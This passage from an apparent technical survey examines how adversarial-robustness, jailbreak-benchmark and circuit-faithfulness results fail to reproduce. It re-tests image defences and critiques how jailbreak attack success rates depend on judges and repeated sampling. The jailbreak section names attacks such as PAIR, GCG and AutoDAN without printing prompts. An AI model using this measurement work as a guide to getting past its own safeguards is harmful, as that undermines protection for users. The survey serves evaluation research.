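- z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits.

For logits of 10, 8 and 2, with the correct class first, DLR is −2/8 = −0.25, and the softmax function gives the second-ranked class a probability of about 12%. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the network's decisions and leaves DLR at −0.25, but the second-ranked class's probability now rounds to zero and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

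A published network's measured robustness can depend on which loss function the attack uses. One CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 79.7% under the cross-entropy version of APGD and 41.2% under the DLR version. For another network, the figures were 89.5% and 0.0%.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks that always give the same answer to the same input. For all but one, accuracy was lower than in the original paper. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. All nine tests of randomised defences also gave lower accuracy, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

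Of the 25 networks tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 16 scored within six points of the reported figure, nearly all of them lower, and the other nine lost between 11 and 40 points. The original attacks were slightly too weak against the first group and had largely failed against the second.

One MNIST network has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy, so it can be used to check how close AutoAttack's estimate is to the true value. The bound is 93.32% and AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. The original paper had reported 96.38%.

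AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples that a tailored attack finds. It left the k-winners-take-all defence with 18.5% accuracy, compared with 0.16% under the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues, although the networks tested may have differed. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspect inputs.

### Defences for graph networks

Graph neural networks classify items, such as papers in a citation network, by their links as well as their own features. An attacker can add or remove links before or after training. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack.

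One study re-tested seven defences for graph neural networks, mostly the most cited of each type. The researchers chose them before running any experiments. All seven were less robust than their papers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended network. The largest failure was SVD-GCN, which simplifies the graph before classification. Adaptive attacks that changed at most 5% of the links cut its accuracy to 24% when made before training and to 9% when made afterwards.

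Breaking a published defence is not always difficult. The first working attack on one defence took about half an hour, and the first on SVD-GCN took three days. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it.

### SABRE: four versions of one defence

SABRE filters noise out of an image before classifying it. Diallo and Patras presented it in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. They reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traced the result to a mistake in the evaluation code.

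The SABRE paper contained warning signs. SABRE scored about 93% against attacks with a budget of 0.5, although an attacker with that budget can turn any image plain grey. On a set of speech recordings, its score rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under 20-step PGD.

The code applied BPDA to the filter, so the attack used a crude substitute for the filter's gradient. The filter was already differentiable, so BPDA discarded useful information. When Carlini changed one line to remove BPDA, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

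SABRE's authors accepted this result but released new versions, which Carlini also broke:

| Version | What made the attack fail | Carlini's change | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unnecessary BPDA | Removed it | 0% accuracy |
| 2 | A new rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% accuracy, on a network he trained himself |
| 3 | Another rounding step, with a gradient of zero | Left the step out during the search | 0% accuracy, down from an apparent 90% |
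| 4 | Following the gradient made the network more accurate | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy |

SABRE's authors first told Carlini that they had accidentally left out rounding, an essential part of the defence. They later said that the fourth version, which had no rounding, matched the original experiments. The two statements cannot both be true. The supplied PGD test gave 100% accuracy on the fourth version instead of the 93% in the paper, so SABRE also fails the simpler test of reproducing its published accuracy.

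In a reply that Carlini prints in full, the authors say they took "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the strongest of several existing attacks for each image. They considered an attack designed specifically against SABRE outside the paper's scope. Most readers would take the term to mean a much stronger claim. On the budget of 0.5, the authors agree with the theory but answer that an attack may not find the adversarial changes that exist. This concedes the main point, because the score then measures the attack's failure and gives little information about the network. Their reply covers Carlini's criticisms of the paper but not his later attacks on the code.

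### Ensemble Everything Everywhere and a bug in the attack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan introduced another defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and makes predictions from several of the network's layers. A function called CrossMax then combines the predictions and limits the influence of any one layer.

In November 2024 a group that included Carlini and Tramèr reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Fort could not reproduce this with his own code, so he examined the group's. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's image instead of the original. When he re-ran it, the total change was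 about 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. Over 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255.

The group acknowledged the mistake and published a corrected report with new co-authors, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). It uses 100 images to test networks trained with the defence's official code. Each row below adds to the attack in the row above it, starting from PGD.

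| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a second one lowered the scores to 10.9% and 13.6%. With only 100 images, the sampling error is about six or seven points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10.

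Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial examples to disk and check them with a separate script, which loads the original images and the complete defence. It can compare each altered image with its original, which would have caught the budget error at once. It also guards against the opposite mistake, in which an attack fools a simplified model but not the real defence.

Fort maintains that the defence has meaningful robustness. He reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger network than the one in the original attack. His result doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because the networks differ and a better attack might lower his figure. Both figures are far below the 48% estimated with AutoAttack.

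Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a failure of the network. When he showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of labels, most people chose the network's new label, for example calling a house a road. If people also see a road, the network's answer is arguably reasonable. But two images are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own altered images looked like the new class. They add that ME-Net also produced recognisable changes but had little robustness.

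### Testing the attack

The re-tests above all needed someone to build a stronger attack. A simpler approach is to check whether the original attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed such a test in 2022. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Draw some random images well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
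2. Keep all of the network except its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the inner images from those at the limit.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the test image.

The new layer must separate the two groups perfectly, so every image at the limit is a valid adversarial example. An adequate attack should therefore succeed almost every time, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try random guessing, because the test is too easy if guessing succeeds.

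The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed. Nine of the 11 defences had already fallen to stronger attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two themselves. One had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but its attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The code had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the network behaved differently during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 lowered accuracy to about 1%. (The two changes came together, so the effect of batch normalisation alone is unknown.)

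Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the class the network predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because the modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

Failing the test also does not prove that a defence is weak, since four of the stronger attacks failed it but still broke the defences. The test is more useful as a reason to distrust a high score. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the attack found only 60% of the planted examples.

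Pintor and colleagues monitor the attack while it runs, using six indicators that each identify a particular fault and a way to fix it.

| Fault | What the indicator checks | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable derivative | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA |
| Random or noisy gradients | Tiny changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| A successful image discarded | An earlier image fooled the model but the last one did not | Keep the best image |
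| Attack stopped too early | The last ten steps still made at least 1% of the total progress | More steps or larger ones |
| Part of the defence ignored | The image fools a simplified model but not the real one | Include the whole defence |
| Attack stuck where the loss is flat | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Change the loss |

The third fault affected PGD in four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks. Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to correct the evaluations of seven defences. They also examined six more networks from a popular benchmark and concluded that the robustness claims made for them might be unreliable.

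The modified network works with any kind of attack but does not identify the fault. The indicators do, but they apply only to attacks that follow gradients, so the two approaches complement each other. An attack that satisfies both may still be too weak, as both groups acknowledge.

### Retraining a defence

A re-test can also give a different number when the tester has to train the network again, because small training choices matter even if the attack is identical. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. AutoAttack's median correction for the 25 CIFAR-10 networks was smaller, at four points.

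Stopping the training attack early and changing the batch normalisation mode mattered less in the same experiments. Stopping the whole training process early is a different choice, which Rice and colleagues recommended in 2020 because robustness on new images can decline as training continues. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 53.4% in Croce and Hein's tests, compared with 44.0% for the one from Mądry and colleagues. The networks may differ in other ways, so early stopping may not explain the whole gap.

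The attack used in adversarial training can greatly affect the accuracy of the baseline. SABRE's paper reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, where Carlini expected about 90%. SABRE's developers attributed the difference to training with seven-step PGD instead of the usual 40 steps. Whatever the cause, the weak baseline made SABRE's improvement look much larger.

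Training against a weak attack can also harm the defence itself. Thermometer encoding did worse than ordinary adversarial training partly because its network was trained against an attack that could not get past the encoding. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several defences combined with adversarial training.

### What released code and weights made possible

Only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues studied had complete public code at the time. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues obtained code for all 13 defences they studied, either publicly or on request, and reading it helped them work out why each evaluation might have failed. Croce and Hein used each defence's original weights where they could and otherwise retrained the network with its authors' code. They could not test some defences because the authors did not reply or could not supply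 a model.

In SABRE's case, the unnecessary BPDA was visible only in the code. The trained weights also mattered, because Carlini first broke the second version on a CIFAR-10 network he had trained himself, and the authors replied that the defence needed different adjustments for that network. He broke the defence on their own trained network the same day they released it.

Attack code needs the same scrutiny. Fort found the budget error in the first attack on his defence by reading the attackers' private repository.

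## Do the same gaps affect research on language models?

The same gaps affect research on language models, and jailbreak research has another source of error that is mostly absent from research on image classifier attacks. A judge (a model, a rule or a person) has to decide whether the language model complied with a request it should have refused, and the judge can be wrong. With an image classifier, a program can check the answer against the correct label.

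In research on how language models work inside, the main score depends on what researchers substitute for the parts of the model they remove. This is a closer parallel to the saliency problems.

### What an attack success rate depends on

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for jailbreaks, define the attack success rate (ASR) for a request y as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c( f_T(xᵢ), y )

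- xᵢ is one of the N prompts that an attack produces for the request.
- f_T(xᵢ) is the model's answer, cut off after T tokens (words or pieces of words).
- c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Papers apply this formula differently. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine evaluation setups in earlier papers, which rarely compared the same attacks.

One difference is the set of requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even without an attack, Chu and colleagues had measured success rates of 31% to 52% depending on the model, and up to 94% in some categories. But one of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly violates any policy. Of the ten requests about political activities,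 Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high ASR on such requests is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety.

The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request, can also affect whether a model refuses. Chouldechova and colleagues list it among the settings that define the system under test, but their experiments vary only the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next token. Raising one of these, the temperature, makes the choice more random, so the model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

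Because a language model's answers can vary randomly, an attack is more likely to succeed at least once if it gets more attempts. In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, an established attack. They sampled 392 answers per request for their method and one for GCG. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. The two percentages measure success over different numbers of attempts, so the gap between them is not evidence that the new method is better.

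Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 requests and 49 decoding settings, sampling 49 answers per request under each setting. The attack success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random.

Suppose a model with little randomness always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80. With more randomness, it answers each of the 100 requests 20% of the time. If each request is tried once, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20% in both cases. If each request is tried 49 times and one answer is enough to count as a success, the ASR is still 20% in the first case but nearly 100% in the second.

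A fair baseline for an attack that gets 50 attempts is therefore the unchanged request, asked 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this baseline on Llama 2 7B, using the requests from Chu and colleagues, and it scored 83%. The best attack tested by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% on the same model. The two groups used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but most of the 17 attacks that Chu and colleagues compared had scored below 60%.

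### A judge that favours one attack

Suppose that an attack truly succeeds at a rate α. The judge detects a share TPR of the successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures (the false positive rate). On average, the measured rate is

measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose two attacks each succeed 30% of the time, and a judge detects 90% of the successes for both. The judge wrongly counts 5% of the first attack's failures as successes, but 25% of the second's, perhaps because the second attack produces odd answers that the judge misclassifies.

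| | True successes detected | Failures wrongly flagged | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.270 | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 | 30.5% |
| Second attack | 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.270 | 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175 | 44.5% |

The second attack seems 14 points better, although the two are equally effective. Testing more requests would not help, because the error is not due to chance. Someone who knows the judge's error rates for each attack can correct it by rearranging the formula:

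α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 30% for both attacks. Estimating the error rates requires people to label a sample of answers from each attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

The judge's overall accuracy is not enough for this correction. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on two models that both comply half the time, yet the measured compliance rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge detects 90% of compliant responses and wrongly flags 30% of the rest for the first model, but detects 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second.

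Uneven error has occurred in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful. The judge in the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues counted some answers that contained only an end-of-text marker as successes, until the researchers filtered them out.

Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of marking each failed answer as a success, it will wrongly mark at least one of 50 failed answers about 39.5% of the time. A longer search for a jailbreak can therefore push the ASR above the true success rate. In image attacks, by contrast, a longer search can only bring measured robust accuracy closer to its true value, provided that the attack stays within its perturbation budget.

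### The dispute over answer length

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model generates could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They used a judge common in earlier papers, which searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Because there was no standard length across papers, they called comparisons between papers "effectively meaningless" and set the length at 512 tokens.

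Chouldechova and colleagues interpret the same result differently. They suggest that the attack success rate fell as answers got longer "plausibly" because the judge's error rate varies with length. They mention this in passing and do not test it.

Their explanation is convincing for the phrase search. If a model restates a request before refusing it and the answer stops before the refusal, the judge wrongly counts a success, and a longer answer would correct the mistake. But a longer answer can also cause a mistake, for example when a model complies and then adds an apology that contains a refusal phrase.

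The two sides are closer than they appear, because Mazeika and colleagues also replaced the judge. They trained a Llama 2 model to recognise successful answers, and its labels matched human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for a GPT-4 judge from earlier work and 70% for the phrase search. The phrase search was correct on only 28% of random harmless paragraphs, none of which should count as successes.

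It is still unclear whether a fixed length limit is enough once the judge is better. Under a limit of 512 tokens, one model may stop after 50 and another may use all 512. If the new judge also makes more errors on long answers, its errors will still affect the two models unequally. Human annotators could settle this by labelling the same answers cut off at several lengths. If the success rate based on human labels also changes with length, then length is part of what the benchmark measures and papers should standardise it. If only the judge's rate changes, the difference comes from the judge's errors.

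### Eight attacks and three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. It used 50 harmful requests and three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and Qwen3-30B, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was, following instructions from the earlier StrongREJECT benchmark. The table gives each attack's success rate (ASR) averaged over the three models.

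| Attack | Phrase search | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The attack in the first row ranks first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to this attack and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English, without refusing or helping. The trained classifier scores DeepInception at 0% while the Qwen3 judge scores it at 37.3%, so the classifier is not simply a stricter version of the phrase search. Differences this large could easily exceed the 5.7-point average gap between rebuilt and published attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*.

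The choice of judge changed the ranking of the models much less than the ranking of the attacks. Under every judge, Vicuna had the highest average attack success rate (ASR) over the eight attacks, Qwen3-8B had the second highest and Llama 2 had the lowest.

The ranking of two attacks also reversed when Nguyen and colleagues gave both the same limit on answers per request. On Vicuna, with the Qwen3 judge, Rewriting first scored 64% with up to 25 answers, and DeepInception scored 32% with one. With up to five answers each, Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also cut Rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

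They also sent Llama 2 the unchanged requests. With one answer per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under the phrase search, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge, while one of the researchers estimated it at about 42% from an informal reading. Much of the phrase search's 100% therefore came from useless answers, some of them incoherent. But even the lowest estimate is far above zero, which suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

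The study cannot show which judge is right. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge against human labels or repeat the full experiment to measure chance variation. The phrase search also counted a success if any of several answers passed, whereas the classifier scored only one answer, chosen by a separate model. Part of the disagreement may come from this difference rather than from how the judges score the same text.

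The Qwen3 judge may be biased towards some attacks, too. Qwen3-30B also generated the prompts for PAP, which ranks first under that judge. PAP received the maximum score on all 50 requests to Vicuna. This may reflect a strong attack on a weak model, but a result this uniform needs an independent check.

### The faithfulness of a circuit

Interpretability projects often have ordinary code problems, such as the missing packages that MechEvalAgent found. The more basic difficulty is that researchers can score the same explanation in several defensible ways.

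Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has several attention heads that pass information between tokens and a small network that processes each token separately. A circuit is a subset of these components, or of the connections between them, that researchers say performs a particular task. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary".

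To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means replacing the activations there (the numbers that those components output) with other values. They then compare how strongly the model still prefers the right name:

faithfulness = ( F_Mary − F_John ) / ( M_Mary − M_John ) × 100%

M is the complete model's logit for each name, and F is the logit after ablation. A score of 100% means the circuit alone gives the same preference between the names as the whole model. A score above 100% means the circuit's preference is stronger, and a negative score means it favors the wrong name.

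Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices in this test:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths;
- which value to put in;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to remove the original signal or restore it in an altered sentence;
- whether to change the circuit itself or everything outside it.

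They compared seven earlier papers, and no two had made the same six choices.

The original study of the GPT-2 circuit reported a faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues varied the method, some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score, and ablating every token position lowered it. Ablating connections at specific positions, which best matched the original description of the circuit, gave a median score well over 100%.

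The order of averaging also affects the circuit's percentage score. Suppose the complete model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

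Scores for single sentences varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not in many individual cases. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider this kind of variation largely harmless. The score is a ratio, so it can become extreme when the complete model has almost no preference. If a circuit is off by 1, its score is off by 25 percentage points when the model's preference is 4, but by 10,000 points when the preference is 0.01. This explains the extreme values well, but it is less clear whether it explains the wide spread that Miller and colleagues also found among the middle half of the sentences.

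### Fill values for activations

The replacement value in an ablation serves the same purpose as the fill value in a faithfulness test for saliency maps. Zero is a common but arbitrary choice for both, and zero or random noise can push a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Researchers therefore often instead use the average activation over similar sentences (mean ablation) or the activation from one altered sentence (resample ablation).

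As with saliency methods, a mismatch between the method and the test can make a good method look bad. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from known instructions, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One of these transformers calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only information about position. Resample ablation replaces the connection's activation with one from another input, which leaves that information intact, so the circuit does not need the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection.

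Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on this model. The methods used resample ablation or an approximation of it, but the "correct" circuit was the one for zero ablation, and none of them fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for resample ablation instead, all three recovered it perfectly. (They had also adjusted two of the methods to work on connections.)

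If two reasonable fill values rank saliency methods differently, neither ranking is good evidence that one method is more faithful in general, but if two kinds of ablation give different circuits, both circuits can be correct. In the GPT-2 example, zero ablation also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the components that compute this. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that information and tests only how the model chooses between the names. The two ablations therefore test different tasks, and a circuit for one may fail the test for the other.

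Parts of an input are also easier to replace naturally in text than in images. A researcher can change the names in a sentence and leave the rest alone, but there is no obvious way to remove a given pixel from a photograph.

### New data, new wording and new seeds

Circuits can also change when the ablation method stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a statistical estimate whose error papers should report. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, resampling each dataset 100 times and searching for the circuit again each time. They compared pairs of circuits by the intersection over union (IoU) of their connections.

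Méloux and colleagues found instability at every stage. The effect of a single connection varied widely between inputs, even when they calculated it exactly. The fast approximations that most researchers use added more noise. The final step, which keeps only the most important connections, turned small differences in score into different circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes.

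Better scoring removes some of this variation. A common method, EAP-IG, applies integrated gradients inside the model. It multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path between two inputs. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, then add the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × 1 = 1, while the new method gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, which is the real effect. Across four samples of 1,000 sentences each, the new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

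Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject–verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. A published circuit for subject–verb agreement may therefore depend on the mix of templates in the dataset, and Wu and colleagues doubt that one circuit can cover every phrasing.

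How stable a circuit needs to be depends on its use. Some circuits consist of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses such circuits to change the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. With two different draws of example data, the circuits' connections had an average overlap of 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on the other. The adjustments calculated from the circuits were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and they changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. This may be stable enough for controlling a model, but an overlap of 0.58 is poor for explaining which connections produce the behaviour. The experiment changed only the examples, so it doesn't show whether a sparse autoencoder trained from another seed would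 find the same features.

Much higher stability is possible, at least for image classifiers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for a circuit under 1,000 random deletions from the data. Across 40 seeds and 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between any two runs stayed above 0.95, even for the least stable classes. The seeds change only the random deletions and not the network, so the result does not show what would happen after retraining.

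Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of small language models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes, so that researchers could study the effects of retraining. Most runs followed a similar course, with a few outliers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used four of the sizes to study attention heads that focus on the previous token. These heads appeared at around the 1,000th training step in every size, and different seeds of the same model followed very similar curves. Their position in the network varied more, as expected, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Retraining a model would therefore probably reproduce the timing of these heads, but the head with a given number might not do the same job.

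## Which practices make these results reproducible?

Researchers have proposed many remedies, from shared benchmarks to cryptographic signatures. Most help with code that does not run or numbers that do not match. Fewer help with numbers that are repeatable but misleading. Most of the proposed remedies have little direct evidence of how well they work.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers under fixed conditions. On CIFAR-10, for example, the perturbation budget is 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2. The maintainers run the standard test, AutoAttack, on weights that the developers supply, so the score does not depend on the developers' evaluation script.

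A defence has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradient with respect to the input is not zero over most of the input space.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation procedure each time it classifies an image.

Defences that break these conditions often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. The first condition would have excluded thermometer encoding, and the second random resizing. But the conditions also exclude good defences of these kinds from the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and plan to lift the restrictions if someone develops a reliable standard test for such defences.

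Anyone can also submit the result of an attack other than AutoAttack on a network listed on RobustBench. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy from any evaluation. An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations and received too few to stay up to date. RobustBench avoids this problem because every entry has at least an AutoAttack score.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if its gradient-free attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached, which suggests gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of one network, which appears to be the k-winners-take-all defence. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and restarting the gradient-free attack 30 times lowered it to 7.4%. The warning was correct for this network, but because the network inspired the warning, the result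 is not independent evidence that it works elsewhere.

RobustBench handles mismatched numbers well and catches many false claims. It does less to make model weights available, because developers must share them with the maintainers but need not publish them. Developers who run AutoAttack themselves can temporarily withhold the weights from the maintainers too, but the leaderboard then marks their entry as unverified.

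Some researchers consider AutoAttack, the standard attack, too slow. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) criticises its "massive number of iterations". But Pintor and colleagues describe a rival that searches automatically over many attack settings, which beats AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. A faster standard test would be easier to run on every new defence, but it would have to find adversarial examples at least as well as the current one.

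### Toolkits with pinned versions

Two groups that use the same release of a toolkit with the same settings run the same calculation, which removes one cause of mismatched numbers. A later release can change the defaults, so naming the toolkit alone is not enough. Authors can pin the version by recording the exact release of the toolkit and of every package it depends on.

The evidence that pinning software versions helps is indirect. The agent in the ReproBridge experiments did worse without the environment setup, but that setup contained more than version numbers.

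Shared code for loading networks helps too. Croce and colleagues note that even when weights are public, small differences in architecture and input scaling make it slow to test several networks in one program. Their Model Zoo, a collection of more than 80 robust networks, handles these differences so that each user doesn't have to.

Pinning a toolkit's version also preserves its bugs. For example, pinning a version of PGD that discards successful adversarial examples would reproduce the inflated robust accuracy exactly. Important results are therefore worth checking with a second implementation.

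### Stored prompts, images and scores

To check a published average, other researchers need the individual results behind it. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, keeps a public store of prompts, the models' answers, and the judge's decision on each answer. Each entry also records the attack's settings, its success rate, and the number of queries it made to the model.

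With the model's answers available, another group can apply a different judge without repeating the attack. Any change in the success rate must then come from the judge rather than the attack. Without the answers, these two causes are hard to tell apart. The answers are probably the most useful single thing to release for jailbreak research, given how much the ranking of eight attacks changed across three judges in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues.

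Publishing working jailbreaks could also help people misuse models, so researchers have often withheld them. *JailbreakBench* defends publication on the grounds that developers can use the prompts to train models to resist such attacks.

For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image:

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ c(a, xᵢ)

Here c(a, xᵢ) is 1 if the network still classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the minimum over attacks, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.

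If one attack breaks images 1 to 4 in a set of ten and another breaks images 4 to 7, robust accuracy is 60% under each attack but 30% under the two combined. From the two averages alone, a reader can tell only that the combined figure is between 20% and 60%. Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined figure in practice, but only the results for each image can confirm this.

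If researchers release the altered images, as Zhang and colleagues now do, others can use a separate script to check the perturbation budget and the predictions. The files should keep the exact pixel values because rounding can undo a small change.

Releasing saliency maps lets another group recalculate a localisation score at any threshold without running the network, though they still need the network to change the fill value in a faithfulness test. Releasing a score for each image also lets them check whether a method outperforms others consistently or has a higher average because of a few images.

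These files help explain mismatches and expose scoring errors, but they cannot reveal adversarial examples that the attack failed to find, because even a weak attack produces a fully consistent set of files.

### Checklists and artifact review

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a challenge in which volunteers tried to verify accepted papers. The challenge covered only 173 of 1,427 accepted papers, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. Keita and Homan object that authors fill in the checklists themselves and nobody verifies their answers. At NeurIPS 2024, researchers tested a language model that compared authors' answers with the text of their papers. It could detect missing error bars but could not determine whether printed error bars came from real runs.

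Many items in the robustness checklist by Carlini and colleagues are experiments for which the correct outcome is known, such as attacks with a very large budget or with twice as many steps. SABRE's published results would have failed the large-budget check, whereas a question such as "Did you report your attack settings?" would not have exposed the problem.

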